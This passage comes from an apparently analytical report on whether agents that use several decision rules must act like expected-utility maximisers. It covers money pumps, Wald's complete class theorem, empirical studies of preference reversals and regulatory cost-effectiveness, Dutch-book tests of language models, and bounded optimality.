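No alternative scores higher on this formula, so none saves more hours for the same money, or the same hours for less. The same holds for any other single limit. An agent with two limits wastes something only on days when it pays for one hour and refuses another that costs less. If every toll in the region is less than £4, the agent pays them all and wastes nothing.

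The memory that protected agents from money pumps helps only a little here. An agent with Thornley's rule won't choose anything worse than an option it has turned down. If it has already refused the three routine offers, it won't pay £18 for a single hour. But if the urgent offer comes first, it hasn't yet turned down anything better, so it pays.

The example works only if money can move between the two kinds of job, so that £18 not spent on the urgent parcel can pay for tolls on the routine ones. It also assumes that an hour is worth the same on both kinds of job. The firm's manager may value an urgent hour at £20 and a routine one at £4. In that case the alternative gives up £20 of value to gain £3 in cash and three routine hours worth £12 in total, so the agent's choices were right.

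Yudkowsky considers a similar reply, in which Robert values one ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds. He answers with an example in which Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. She would have done better to keep what she had, whatever an orange is worth to her.

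The delivery agent can make Alice's mistake if it has a third rule that lets an urgent parcel wait an hour when two routine parcels then each arrive an hour sooner. Suppose it delays one urgent parcel under this rule, pays an £18 toll to save an hour on another, and turns down two routine hours at £5 each. It could instead have sent the first urgent parcel on time, refused the toll and bought the two routine hours for £10. The total delay would have been the same for urgent parcels and for routine ones, and the agent would have spent £8 less.

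With only the first two rules, any pair of limits is consistent if the manager can say that the hours differ. With the third rule, some pairs are inconsistent even if the hours differ, because limits of £20 and £4 imply that an urgent hour is worth five routine ones. Ten goods have 45 pairwise exchange rates, and if the rates are consistent, nine of them can determine the other 36. An agent with a separate rule for each pair can therefore be inconsistent in many more ways than one that puts a price on each good.

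The example also assumes that somebody, or some learning process, can set the two limits with both kinds of job in view. The agent doesn't have to compare offers across contexts itself. When it pays £18 at nine in the morning, it may not know that cheaper hours will come up at three, but a common limit of £10 would still have led it to the better choices. If no routine offers come, however, the £10 limit leaves the agent with more money and less time, which is not clearly better. Whether a pair of limits is wasteful therefore depends on the offers the agent will meet.

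### When no policy does better in every state

So far we have assumed that the agent knows what each option would bring. Wald's complete class theorem extends the reasoning to uncertainty. In *Complete Class* (2018), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski prefers the theorem to money pumps and Dutch books. With those arguments, we criticise an agent's actual decisions by pointing to what would happen in imaginary games with an exploiter. The theorem is about whether the agent could better make the decisions it really faces, so we can point out a mistake by showing the agent how to do better.

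Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, states the theorem for an agent that sees a signal and then acts. The setup consists of a list of possible states of the world, the probability of each signal in each state, a set of actions, and a loss for each action in each state. A policy's risk in a state is its average loss there. One policy dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A policy is admissible if no other policy dominates it.

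According to the theorem, with finitely many states, a policy is admissible if and only if it minimises average risk for some set of probabilities that gives every state a positive chance. These probabilities are called a prior because they describe how likely the states are before the signal arrives. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) covers the finite case.

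Take the van that has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel, one of which is clear each morning. It gets a traffic reading that is right 80 per cent of the time in either state. A wrong choice has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0. There are four policies that don't involve chance. If p is the probability that the bridge is the clear one, their risks are:

| Policy | Risk if the bridge is clear | Risk if the tunnel is clear | Average risk |
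|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the bridge | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| Always take the tunnel | 1 | 0 | p |
| Follow the reading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do the opposite of the reading | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In both states, doing the opposite of the reading is worse than following it, so it is dominated and no prior makes it the best policy. Following the reading is best when p and 1 − p are both above 0.2, so when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If p is above 0.8, the best policy is to always take the bridge, and if p is below 0.2, it is to always take the tunnel.

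A van can follow the reading with two rules, "if the reading says bridge, take the bridge" and "if it says tunnel, take the tunnel". It stores no probabilities and calculates no averages, yet it acts exactly like an agent that started with a prior of, say, 0.6, updated it on the reading and minimised its expected loss. A pair of if-then rules can therefore be Bayesian in effect, producing the choices that probability theory would recommend. An observer could infer only that the van's "belief" lies between 0.2 and 0.8, just as Robert's choices didn't reveal an exact price.

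We can see why the theorem holds by drawing each policy as a point, with its risk in one state on the horizontal axis and its risk in the other on the vertical axis. The agent may also choose between policies at random, which adds all the points on the straight lines between them. Demski shows why these random choices are needed with an example in which higher scores are better. One action scores 2 in each of two worlds, a second scores 1 and 10, and a third scores 10 and 1. Neither the second nor the third beats the first in both worlds, but tossing a coin to choose between them scores 5.5 on average in each world.

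With the random policies included, the points form a solid shape with no dents. The admissible policies lie on its lower left edge, where reducing risk in one state always increases it in the other. At any point on this edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting through it, and the line's slope gives the prior. Conversely, if a policy minimises average risk for a prior that gives both states a positive chance, no policy can dominate it, because a dominating policy would have a lower average.

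The prior therefore works like Robert's price for a life. It sets how much extra loss the agent will accept in one state to avoid a given loss in the other. As with prices, two rules that are each fine alone can be wasteful together if they use different rates. Suppose the van's reading comes from a camera on half the mornings, chosen at random, and from the radio on the others. Each source is right 80 per cent of the time. The van always takes the bridge on camera mornings and the tunnel on radio mornings.

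Each of these rules is admissible alone. The first fits a prior of at least 0.8 that the bridge is clear, and the second a prior of at most 0.2. But the repertoire that combines them is dominated, because it puts the van on the wrong road half the time in either state, whereas following both readings would do so only 20 per cent of the time. This would change if the camera worked only in fine weather, when the bridge was usually clear, because the context would carry information about the roads.

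### What the theorem takes as given

Anyone who applies the theorem to a repertoire has to supply a loss function first. Thornley objected in *There are no coherence theorems* that supplying a loss function assumes complete and transitive preferences, and the 2026 essay *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* makes a similar objection, that the theorem starts by assuming a utility function. Demski sketches a way to assume less. The agent only ranks what can happen in each state, and coin tosses count as part of the state of the world. The independence axiom then follows from admissibility and doesn't have to be assumed. But the agent still needs a ranking in every state, and an agent with no rule for some comparison doesn't have one.

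The theorem also applies to only one problem at a time. Suppose the same software chooses roads, with its loss measured in minutes of delay, and writes to customers, with its loss measured in complaints. It could have an admissible policy for each problem without any exchange rate between minutes and complaints. If neither problem affects the other, the two policies together minimise the weighted sum of the losses whatever weights we choose, so they fit many utility functions and we have no reason to pick one.

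Stein's paradox, which Rougier mentions, shows why it can matter whether losses are added together. Suppose a firm estimates the delays, in minutes, on three unrelated roads from one measurement of each. The measurements are 2, 1 and 2, and each has a normally distributed error with a variance of 1. If the loss is the total squared error, shrinking all three measurements by a fraction that depends on their combined size does better on average than taking each at face value, whatever the true delays are. Here the fraction is one ninth, which gives estimates of about 1.8, 0.9 and 1.8 minutes. The gain is only in the total, and for some true delays shrinking makes the estimate for one road worse on average. Using a separate rule for each road is therefore dominated if the errors add up to a single loss, but not if each error matters to a different person.

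Rougier gives two other reasons for caution. A policy can be inadmissible without anyone knowing which policy dominates it, so a statistician who learns that their method is inadmissible may have nothing better to switch to. The obvious policy in Stein's problem uses maximum likelihood, which is still the main way to estimate quantities in large areas of applied statistics. Rougier also says that the definition of dominance assumes the two policies take about the same resources to compute. Agents often use rules because the alternatives take more computing, so this assumption may well fail for them.

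The theorem also requires the reliability of the signal as an input. Demski thinks it odd to assume such probabilities in an argument for using probability, and removes them by treating each combination of state and signal as a separate world. For example, a clear bridge with a correct reading is one world, and a clear bridge with a wrong reading is another. This makes the theorem more general, but in the van's example, following the reading no longer dominates doing the opposite, because doing the opposite has no loss in the two worlds where the reading is wrong. If we give each of those worlds a probability of 0.4 and each of the other two 0.1, doing the opposite is best, with an expected loss of 0.2.

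All four of the van's policies are admissible in this version, and so is the repertoire with the camera and the radio. The argument against that repertoire relied on knowing that both sources were right 80 per cent of the time and that chance decided which one the van had. An agent's developer may know facts like these, but they don't come from the theorem.

The essay on reflective stability tries to do without a loss function. It considers an agent that must choose a successor before it knows what situation the successor will face. The agent is reflectively stable if it picks a successor that would act as it would have acted itself. The essay proves that a stable agent must maximise expected utility if its behaviour depends only on the lotteries on offer. The first step of the proof shows that a stable agent can't make opposite trade-offs by turning down a shift in the odds from A to B in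 one situation and the reverse shift in another.

That would exclude a repertoire whose rules strike different trade-offs, but many repertoires already fail the theorem's condition about lotteries. The delivery agent pays £12 for an hour when the job sheet is marked "urgent" and refuses the same offer when it is marked "routine". Unless the two hours are different outcomes, its behaviour depends on something other than the lotteries, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

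### Contexts that share a resource

Wentworth argued that the theorems have content once we know what an agent's resources are, but he doesn't think anyone has found the right theorem yet. He is persuaded because so many different theorems, along with some empirical results, point in the same direction. He expects the right theorem to describe something more like a market of utility maximisers than a single maximiser, and to explain what makes something a resource, which the present theorems take as given.

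His best guess is that an agent makes decisions in many loosely connected contexts, and that a small amount of summary information, which we call resources, carries all the influence of one context on another. Buying a kidney on Monday has almost nothing to do with buying printer paper on Tuesday, except that the money spent on the kidney is no longer available for the paper, so an agent that wastes nothing on Monday has the most options on Tuesday.

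This is a sketch, not a theorem, but it fits repertoires well. The rules for two contexts can work in completely different ways and share no information without wasting resources, as long as they put the same value on the resource that connects them. A manager who knows the usual tolls could give every rule a limit of £10 an hour and apply each one separately, without calculating the utility of a whole day. The sketch doesn't explain how to compare the things the resource buys. If money buys hours in one context and fewer complaints in another, we can't say whether two rules put the same value on it until we know how many complaints an hour is worth.

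Wentworth and David Lorell proved a small theorem of this kind, without trades or adversaries, in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). In their model, an agent moves from state to state, each action has a known result, and only the final state has value. If the agent could move to any state at each step but always stays where it is, whichever state it starts in, its policy can be optimal only if all final states are equally good. The proof does not hold if the agent is unsure which state it is in. It also requires that earlier steps have no value, because otherwise any policy is optimal for some set of rewards, as Shah's function showed. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence mainly constrains agents that act for the sake of distant results. The delivery agent's rules affect one such result, the money left at the end of the month.

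Showing that no ranking of final states fits a policy doesn't show that the agent has lost something. Wentworth's financial markets, for example, are hard to exploit but have no utility function. According to *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, we can infer a utility function from resistance to exploitation only if we also assume that the system won't pass up certain gains. An agent that refuses every toll, even one of a penny, is safe from any broker but passes up a great deal. The argument from wasted resources depends on this assumption, because the delivery agent failed to collect the two hours and £3 rather than having them taken from it.

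Separate budgets can prevent an agent from collecting such gains. Suppose the firm allows £20 a day for urgent jobs and £10 for routine ones, and the agent can't move money between them. If the agent gets the same four offers and buys every hour it can afford, it saves three hours for £28: one urgent hour for £18 and two routine hours for £10. With a single budget of £30, it could have bought the three routine hours for £15. The firm's limits ruled that out, so the agent hasn't followed a dominated strategy, and the firm is responsible for any waste. The agent would be responsible if it had divided the money itself out of habit.

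The firm may have a good reason to keep the budgets separate, because they limit the damage when a rule goes wrong. If customers learn to write "urgent" on everything, the urgent rule can lose at most £20 a day, whereas with a shared budget it could spend the whole £30. A firm that isn't sure of its agent's rules might reasonably accept that separate budgets lose some money when the rules work well.

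Some rules forbid a trade-off altogether, like the purchasing software's rule never to lie to a supplier. No fixed penalty for lying reproduces such a ban in every risky choice, but the ban needn't waste resources. If the software saves as much money as it can without increasing the chance of a lie, it could save more only by making a lie more likely.

A ban wastes resources when it is strict in some cases and lax in others. Software can rarely be certain that a message is true, so a workable rule might forbid any message with more than a 1 per cent chance of being false and ignore smaller risks. Suppose the software blocks a message that has a 2 per cent chance of being false and would save £500, but sends ten messages that each have a 0.9 per cent chance of being false and save £5. Those ten messages save £50 in total, and the expected number of false ones is 0.09. Sending only the first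 message would have saved £500, with an expected number of 0.02. Lowering the threshold only moves the problem to smaller risks, and at zero the software could send almost nothing.

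## What does inconsistency cost in practice?

The agents that have lost money so far in this report were hypothetical. Real people often make inconsistent choices, so if inconsistency does much damage, someone should have measured it. The psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the research literature for such measurements and found very few (*How Bad Is Incoherence?*, 2016).

### The search for victims

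A search for articles that mention money pumps or Dutch books together with transitivity or intransitivity found 107. None describes anyone being repeatedly exploited through circular choices among three or more options. Another search found 200 publications on choices that change when an irrelevant option appears, like the courier firm's switch from the hybrid to the diesel once an electric van was available. None of these showed that such choices had a cost either.

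In case they had missed something, they wrote to a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers who study judgment and decisions. They asked for examples of incoherence that had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. Respondents named ten studies, and only one was worth a closer look. In it, people bet as if two events were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all, which violates the laws of probability. Those bets were hypothetical, though an earlier experiment with real payoffs had a similar result.

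Arkes and colleagues warn that the lack of evidence of costs does not show that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to need testing, or they may have looked for them, found none and failed to get the result published.

### When somebody collects

The best evidence comes from experiments on preference reversals. Take two bets that psychologists have used since 1971:

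- The safe bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50.

On average, the safe bet pays about $3.86 and the long shot about $3.85. Many people would rather play the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. One explanation is that they use different rules for the two tasks, choosing mainly by the chance of winning and pricing mainly by the size of the prize.

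A trader can profit from this. Suppose someone with $2 values the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. They buy the long shot from the trader for $5, which puts them $3 in debt. They swap it for the safe bet, which they prefer, and then sell the safe bet back for $3. They now have no bet and no money, and the trader has gained $2. Economists call this arbitrage.

Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and the principle they violate. Only four of these tested whether people made a reversal and then paid for it. In all four, the experimenters used arbitrage against the participants:

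- Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) started with a reversal rate of 33 per cent. It halved after three rounds of arbitrage and was below 5 per cent after nine.
- Chu and Chu (1990) counted 39 reversals before arbitrage and 5 after at most two trades. In a group with no limit on trades, the count fell from 55 to 1 after three.
- Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that after three rounds, only 2 of their 54 participants still made reversals.
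- Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) saw no fall in the number of reversals, which was already low, but the average cost of each one fell by 39 per cent.

One could conclude from this evidence that inconsistency seldom costs much, because in ordinary life nobody makes the offers that would exploit it. But a defender of the coherence argument can use the same figures to argue that people become consistent once inconsistency costs them something. The four experiments support the defender more directly, because the participants did lose money and most soon stopped.

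Whether people become more consistent seems to depend on the kind of experience they get. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found that preference reversals did not become less common when people made similar choices six times for real money but without arbitrage. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that market experience removed the usual reversal but produced more of the opposite one, in which people choose the long shot but put a higher price on the safe bet. This fits Grace's point that a vulnerability need not make an agent more coherent.

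A fall in reversals also doesn't mean the participants ended up with one utility function. Someone who has lost $2 in this way can lower their price for the long shot, which removes one conflict between two rules but may leave others.

Two further studies in the review suggest that consistent people aren't always better informed or richer. In one, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's estimates were consistent with each other under the laws of probability, and whether they were accurate. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

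In the other, Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011) gave 72 problems to more than 800 people. Those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to risk. But earnings are a poor measure of whether people got what they wanted. Someone who consistently prefers $10 today to $12 next month will earn less but still get what they want.

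### Uneven spending on lives

Rules that make different trade-offs can waste resources even when no trader exploits them. A search for "money pump" won't find research on this, so studies of cost-effectiveness are a better place to look. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected estimates for 587 measures in the United States, from vaccinations to pollution controls. The median measure cost $42,000 per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

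Tengs and John Graham (1996) then took the 185 measures with national figures and calculated what the same money could have achieved. According to a summary Tengs wrote for the think tank NCPA, these measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. If the money had gone to the most cost-effective measures first, it would have saved 1,230,000 years. Tengs and Graham put the difference at 60,200 lives a year. Alternatively, the country could have saved the same number of lives for $31.1 billion a year less. That saving exceeds the $21.4 billion spent, presumably because some of the measures save more money than they cost.

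Here a whole country has the same problem as Robert, the hospital administrator. In the summary's example, screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of them were not screened. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. Moving $45,000 from emission control to screening would have gained 192 years of life and lost about three days.

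The legal scholar Heinzerling (2002) argues in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that the total is badly inflated. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the government had never implemented 79 of those. Yet Tengs told the Senate that the study had assumed no implementation for only 20 measures. The study must therefore have treated at least 59 measures that the government never implemented as at least partly in force, so its calculation reallocated money that nobody was spending. The list also included some measures more than once, with very different costs. For example, one estimate for controlling arsenic from glass plants was $2.3 million per year of life saved, and another was $51 million.

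Heinzerling also objects to what the study counted as a benefit. The study left out non-fatal illnesses and damage to ecosystems, and it discounted future years of life by 5 per cent a year. A pollution control that looks like poor value by this measure may be good value to someone who cares about rivers. The courier firm's manager gave the same kind of answer about urgent and routine hours.

These objections weaken the screening example less than the total, because the example requires only $45,000 and the difference in cost is enormous. But even there, no single agent was choosing between the two, since the phosphorus plants' owners pay for their own filters and can't spend that money on screening newborns instead. An AI agent that does many kinds of work from one account is much more like Robert, so uneven rules could cost it more than they cost a country with many separate budgets.

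### Better choices that conflict

An agent may also have to choose between consistency and good decisions. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that agents with limited time and attention often face this choice.

His main example is someone buying a car. A buyer with a strict rule takes the cheapest car and looks at the safety rating only if two prices are equal. This buyer is consistent but would give up three safety stars to save a dollar. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences under $1,000, and safety differences of one star or less. Suppose there are three cars:

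| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

The second buyer prefers A to B because A is safer and costs only $400 more, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer also prefers C to A, which makes the preferences circular. The delivery agent that ignores cost differences of up to £5 has the same problem.

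To check whether the second rule is better, suppose that each star is worth $600 to the buyer. The strict rule picks the wrong car from every pair. Taking B instead of A saves $400 but gives up safety worth $900, a loss of $500. Taking C instead of B loses $100, and taking C instead of A loses $600. The second rule makes only the last of these mistakes, so over the three pairs it loses half as much as the strict rule.

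However, a buyer who counted each star as $600 and added that to the savings in price would be consistent and would lose nothing. If a star has any fixed value in dollars, a circle of strict preferences must include at least one mistake. Thorstad's example therefore works only for agents that can't feasibly weigh everything, and weighing two features is easy. He replies that agents often can't consider all the available information, and he doubts that there is any quick way to remove the risk of inconsistency without more effort or worse choices.

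Thorstad makes a similar case about judgments. Take-the-best decides on a single cue, which is why it got Lille and Nice wrong. An agent could instead keep checking cues until one city is two ahead of the other. This protects it from a single misleading cue, but it may judge that A is larger than B, B than C, and C than A. At least one of those judgments must be false. Thorstad expects this version to be more accurate but hasn't tested it.

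His argument about larger repertoires is more general. No simple rule works well everywhere, so, up to a point, an agent with more rules is more likely to have a suitable one. But each extra rule may also conflict with an existing one.

A shopper might compare two brands of cereal carefully, pick Mighty Muesli over Good Granola, and then buy it every week out of habit until something prompts another careful comparison. Meanwhile, the makers of Mighty Muesli shrink the box and raise the price. One week the shopper passes up Good Granola at ten cents off. The next week, the shopper compares the brands again and buys Good Granola at full price, although nothing else has changed.

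These choices are inconsistent, and the shopper could have saved ten cents by switching a week earlier. A shopper who used one quick rule every week, "buy the better-quality cereal", would never make this mistake, but would still be buying the small, expensive box of muesli. A careful comparison every week would avoid both problems if it took no time.

Thorstad has to explain how this fits with theorems that link consistency to accuracy. If we measure error by adding up the squared distance of each number from the truth, the person who is 51 per cent confident in both a statement and its opposite has an error of 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002, whether the statement is true or false. Changing both numbers to 50 per cent reduces the error to 0.5. By several common measures of error, we can make any inconsistent set of probabilities more accurate in this way without knowing what is true.

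He answers that the theorems compare finished opinions, while an agent has to choose a method for forming them. Someone who could make all their opinions consistent without giving anything up should do it. But a method that always produces consistent opinions may be slower or cruder than the one it replaces, and this can lose more accuracy than consistency adds.

### What natural selection favours

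Animals are a useful test because natural selection rewards survival and offspring, whether or not an animal's choices fit the axioms. Arkes and colleagues describe a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) in which an animal with circular preferences survives better than one without them. The animal uses one unit of energy in each period. It can store up to 40 units and dies if it has none left. There are three places to look for food:

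| Place | Chance of finding two units of energy | Chance that a predator kills it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | none |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

When its reserves are between 15 and 38 units, the animal does best to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C, because the place it doesn't choose today is still there if it runs short later. C is better than B for food and no more dangerous, so with C to fall back on, the animal can stay safely at A for now and recover quickly if its luck is bad. B is a much poorer fallback, since an animal that started from 15 units and kept feeding there would have about a 5 per cent chance of starving before its reserves were full, compared with about one in 14 million at C. So if the only alternative to A is B, the animal has to build up its reserves early.

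The animal is maximising a single quantity, its chance of survival, though someone who saw only these choices between pairs would conclude that no utility function fits them. "A with C nearby" and "A with B nearby" lead to different futures, so they are different outcomes, much as staying at home was a different outcome for Maurice depending on the alternative. Similarly, the delivery agent might sensibly take a riskier road only when a spare van is free, which could look inconsistent to an observer who didn't know about the van. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* makes the related point that an option's value depends partly on the animal's state, so consistency is hard to test.

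Selection can also favour consistency. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (2017), Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues let male fruit flies choose among genetically different lines of females. The males' preferences formed a single ranking with no cycles, and following that ranking gave them more offspring. The ranking largely held when the researchers impaired the flies' sight or ability to detect chemicals.

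Thorstad suggests that simpler animals are more consistent because they process less information. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* provides evidence against this from a tiny worm. About twice as many worms went to one smell as to another when the third option was a neutral liquid. The preference reversed when the researchers replaced the liquid with a third smell, which only about 10 per cent of the worms chose. The paper's full title attributes this inconsistency to effects within single sensory neurons, so it doesn't seem to be a side effect of sophisticated thinking.

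An odd choice is not necessarily good for the animal. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* argues that apparently irrational choices can be adaptive, but leaves the question of how much such biases affect the monkeys' fitness to future research. The foraging model is stronger evidence because it calculates the benefit, but it favours circular choices only when the available options also affect what the animal can do later.

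### Language models and their copies

Andrews (2026) reports that in *Revealed Rationality*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) found that language models' incoherent probabilities can be directly exploited with Dutch books, and their circular preferences with money pumps. They also proposed ways to correct the models' answers afterwards. These findings show that exploitation is possible, but not that anyone has lost money through it in ordinary use.

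The economists Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how large such losses could be. They gave 15 models the recent price movements of a stock and asked for the chance that the next day's movement would fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a fresh session. One model gave chances of 40 per cent and 38.33 per cent for two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 78.33 per cent, but 81.67 per cent for the two combined. Someone who bet at those odds on each narrow range and against the combined one, with each bet paying a third of a dollar if it won, would make about 1.1 cents whatever happened.

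The average guaranteed profit per dollar ranged from about 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to about 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar use these profits only to measure inconsistency, since nobody could trade against the forecasts. Chance variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, because 95 per cent of the time it gave the same answer in all five attempts. But remarks unrelated to the stock, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made it less consistent.

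The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). This differs sharply from the economists' beliefs about cancer screening. The correlation doesn't refute Thorstad, because Thorstad's trade-off is between methods available to the same agent, whereas a better model can improve in both respects. But it doesn't support the idea that AI systems will become less consistent as they become more capable.

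Making a language model consistent can also be easy. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions about a stock together, its inconsistency almost disappeared, and what remained was about as large as rounding would produce. A person could answer them together too, but a model can do it in seconds. It is hard to know which questions belong together, because users ask them in different sessions and the number of combinations grows quickly. If each stock's next-day outcome falls in one of four ranges, ten stocks have more than a million possible combinations of outcomes.

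An AI agent's inconsistency is more profitable to exploit when many copies of the agent share it. Suppose it costs £20 in test questions to find two prices at which an agent contradicts itself, and each use of the contradiction earns 50p. If there is only one such agent and it notices after a few losses, as most people in the arbitrage experiments did, the search isn't worth the money. If there are 10,000 identical copies, using the contradiction once on each earns £5,000. The copies may not learn from one another's losses, and each can repeat its own mistake unless it keeps a record of past trades or its developer retrains it.

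The loss also depends on the size of the bets. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that multiplying every bet in a Dutch book by the same number multiplies the sure loss by that number. An agent that accepts bets of any size can therefore lose any amount through a tiny inconsistency. A spending limit on each agent caps its loss without making it more consistent, but 10,000 copies would need a shared limit on their total spending.

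Developers can use the same advantages. Andrews notes that they can generate test questions and answers cheaply and in large numbers, which isn't possible with human subjects, and can penalise inconsistent answers in training. They can then apply a single fix to every copy of the model. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that systems which predict the next word will always be vulnerable to Dutch books and money pumps. Even if so, the remaining losses could be very small, as they were when the model saw all 14 questions at once.

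The developer's choice of what to test may matter more. Andrews suggests giving a model a fixed role for each batch of questions and checking consistency only within that role, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. That is reasonable for opinions, but this test would not detect the inconsistency in an agent that pays £18 for an hour as an urgent dispatcher and refuses to pay £5 for an hour as a routine dispatcher, even though both roles spend the same firm's money.

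## Does choosing among rules itself require a utility function?

The urgent and routine dispatchers pay different prices because something decides which of them handles each job. A defender of the coherence argument can use this to argue that an agent with several rules must end up using one of them, and that there must be some reason why it has these rules and not worse ones. If the reason is that they give better results on average, then something has compared average results, which is what an expected-utility maximiser does. On this view, maximisation still happens, but in choosing rules rather than actions.

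### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian (1995) gave this idea a precise form in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They started from the problem that a perfectly rational agent can't exist outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. A program that finds the best action eventually is not much use either. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long would lose on time under tournament rules.

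They therefore asked which program is best, rather than which action is best. Let M be a machine, and let V(l, M, E) be the average utility of what happens when M runs program l in the environments E. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher V. At least one program always meets this standard, because a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs.

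In their simplest model, each rule i takes tᵢ seconds and gives decisions of average quality qᵢ. If every second costs c, the best program is the single rule with the highest value of

qᵢ − c × tᵢ

If there is a known deadline instead, the best program is the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. When the deadline is uncertain, several rules can be better than one. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a machine must send each letter to a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has a quick rule that takes 1 second and has quality 4, and a slow rule that takes 6 seconds and has quality 10. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine scores nothing if it has no answer when that letter arrives.

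| Program | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Quick rule only | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 |
| Slow rule only | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Quick rule, then slow rule | 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.4 |

The third program is best because the machine has the quick answer ready if the letter arrives before the slow rule finishes. While sorting, the machine runs two rules in a fixed order and uses the later answer if there is one, without weighing options.

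### Subtracting the cost of thinking

The cognitive scientists Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people. They call a heuristic resource-rational if, among those the person's brain can run, it has the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort used

The cost is an opportunity cost, because a person who spends a minute on one decision can't spend it on another.

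Suppose the courier firm's software has two rules for finding a route. The quick rule keeps to main roads, takes 1 second and earns £9 a job on average. The slow rule compares every road, takes 31 seconds and earns £10. If each second of waiting costs the firm 2p, the quick rule is worth £8.98 and the slow one £9.38. At 5p a second, they are worth £8.95 and £8.45, so the quick rule is better. The slow rule earns £1 more for 30 extra seconds, so the two are equally good at about 3.3p a second.

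This resembles an older theory by the economist George Stigler, in which a shopper works out how long it is worth searching for a lower price. Stigler's shopper has to solve that problem, whereas in Lieder and Griffiths's account, evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved most such problems, and the person just uses the resulting rule. Lieder and Griffiths don't expect the solutions to be perfect, since experience is limited and a separate heuristic for every situation would take too many resources. They think people may need "heuristics for choosing heuristics". They also say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and offer the formula mainly as a way to build models that experiments can test.

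### Good rules and bad acts

The game theorist Robert Aumann makes a similar distinction, without considering the computation involved. In his 2017 lecture *Rule Rationality*, he contrasts act rationality (choosing the best act in each situation) with rule rationality (choosing, for each *kind* of situation, a rule that is best "on the whole, or usually").

Aumann illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide $100 and another accepts or refuses. If the second person refuses, neither gets anything. The two are strangers and play only once, yet people usually refuse an offer of $20. Judged as a single act, refusing loses them $20. Aumann thinks they are following a rule against letting others take advantage of them, which evolution or learning has favoured because it usually works. People follow the rule out of pride and a wish for revenge, so they don't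 have to calculate its benefits.

Heller and Winter (2015), in *Rule Rationality*, study another advantage of such rules, which is that an opponent may be able to observe them. If the proposer knows that someone refuses anything below $35, the sensible offer is $35. Someone known to accept any gain can expect a lower offer. A rule can therefore do better than choosing each act on its merits, even if thinking takes no time or effort.

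But a good rule may still fail in situations that didn't influence its selection. *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019), restating Aumann's view, says that evolved rules may work poorly in contrived scenarios because evolution works on common ones. Money pumps are highly contrived, so a repertoire could be excellent for ordinary deliveries and still lose money to a broker, much as evolution had not prepared Omohundro's bird for a shiny bumper.

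Aumann's phrase "on the whole, or usually" also covers two standards: being best on average and being best in most situations. Leaving the van uninsured works out better in most years, because most years bring no crash, but it can be far worse on average. Finding the rule that is best on average requires knowing how good or bad each result is, whereas finding the rule that wins in most situations requires only a ranking of the rules in each situation. These rankings may not produce a winner. If three rules rank differently on three equally common kinds of day, each rule can be worse than one of the others on most days, forming the same circle as the routes in the delivery agent's vote. No utility function would then describe the choices of a process that selected rules by the second standard.

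### Whose utility function is it?

Repertoires can be ranked by a utility function that isn't the agent's own. Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function as "external to the agent and its environment". It defines the problem that the designer has to solve, and a design may store it inside the agent but doesn't have to.

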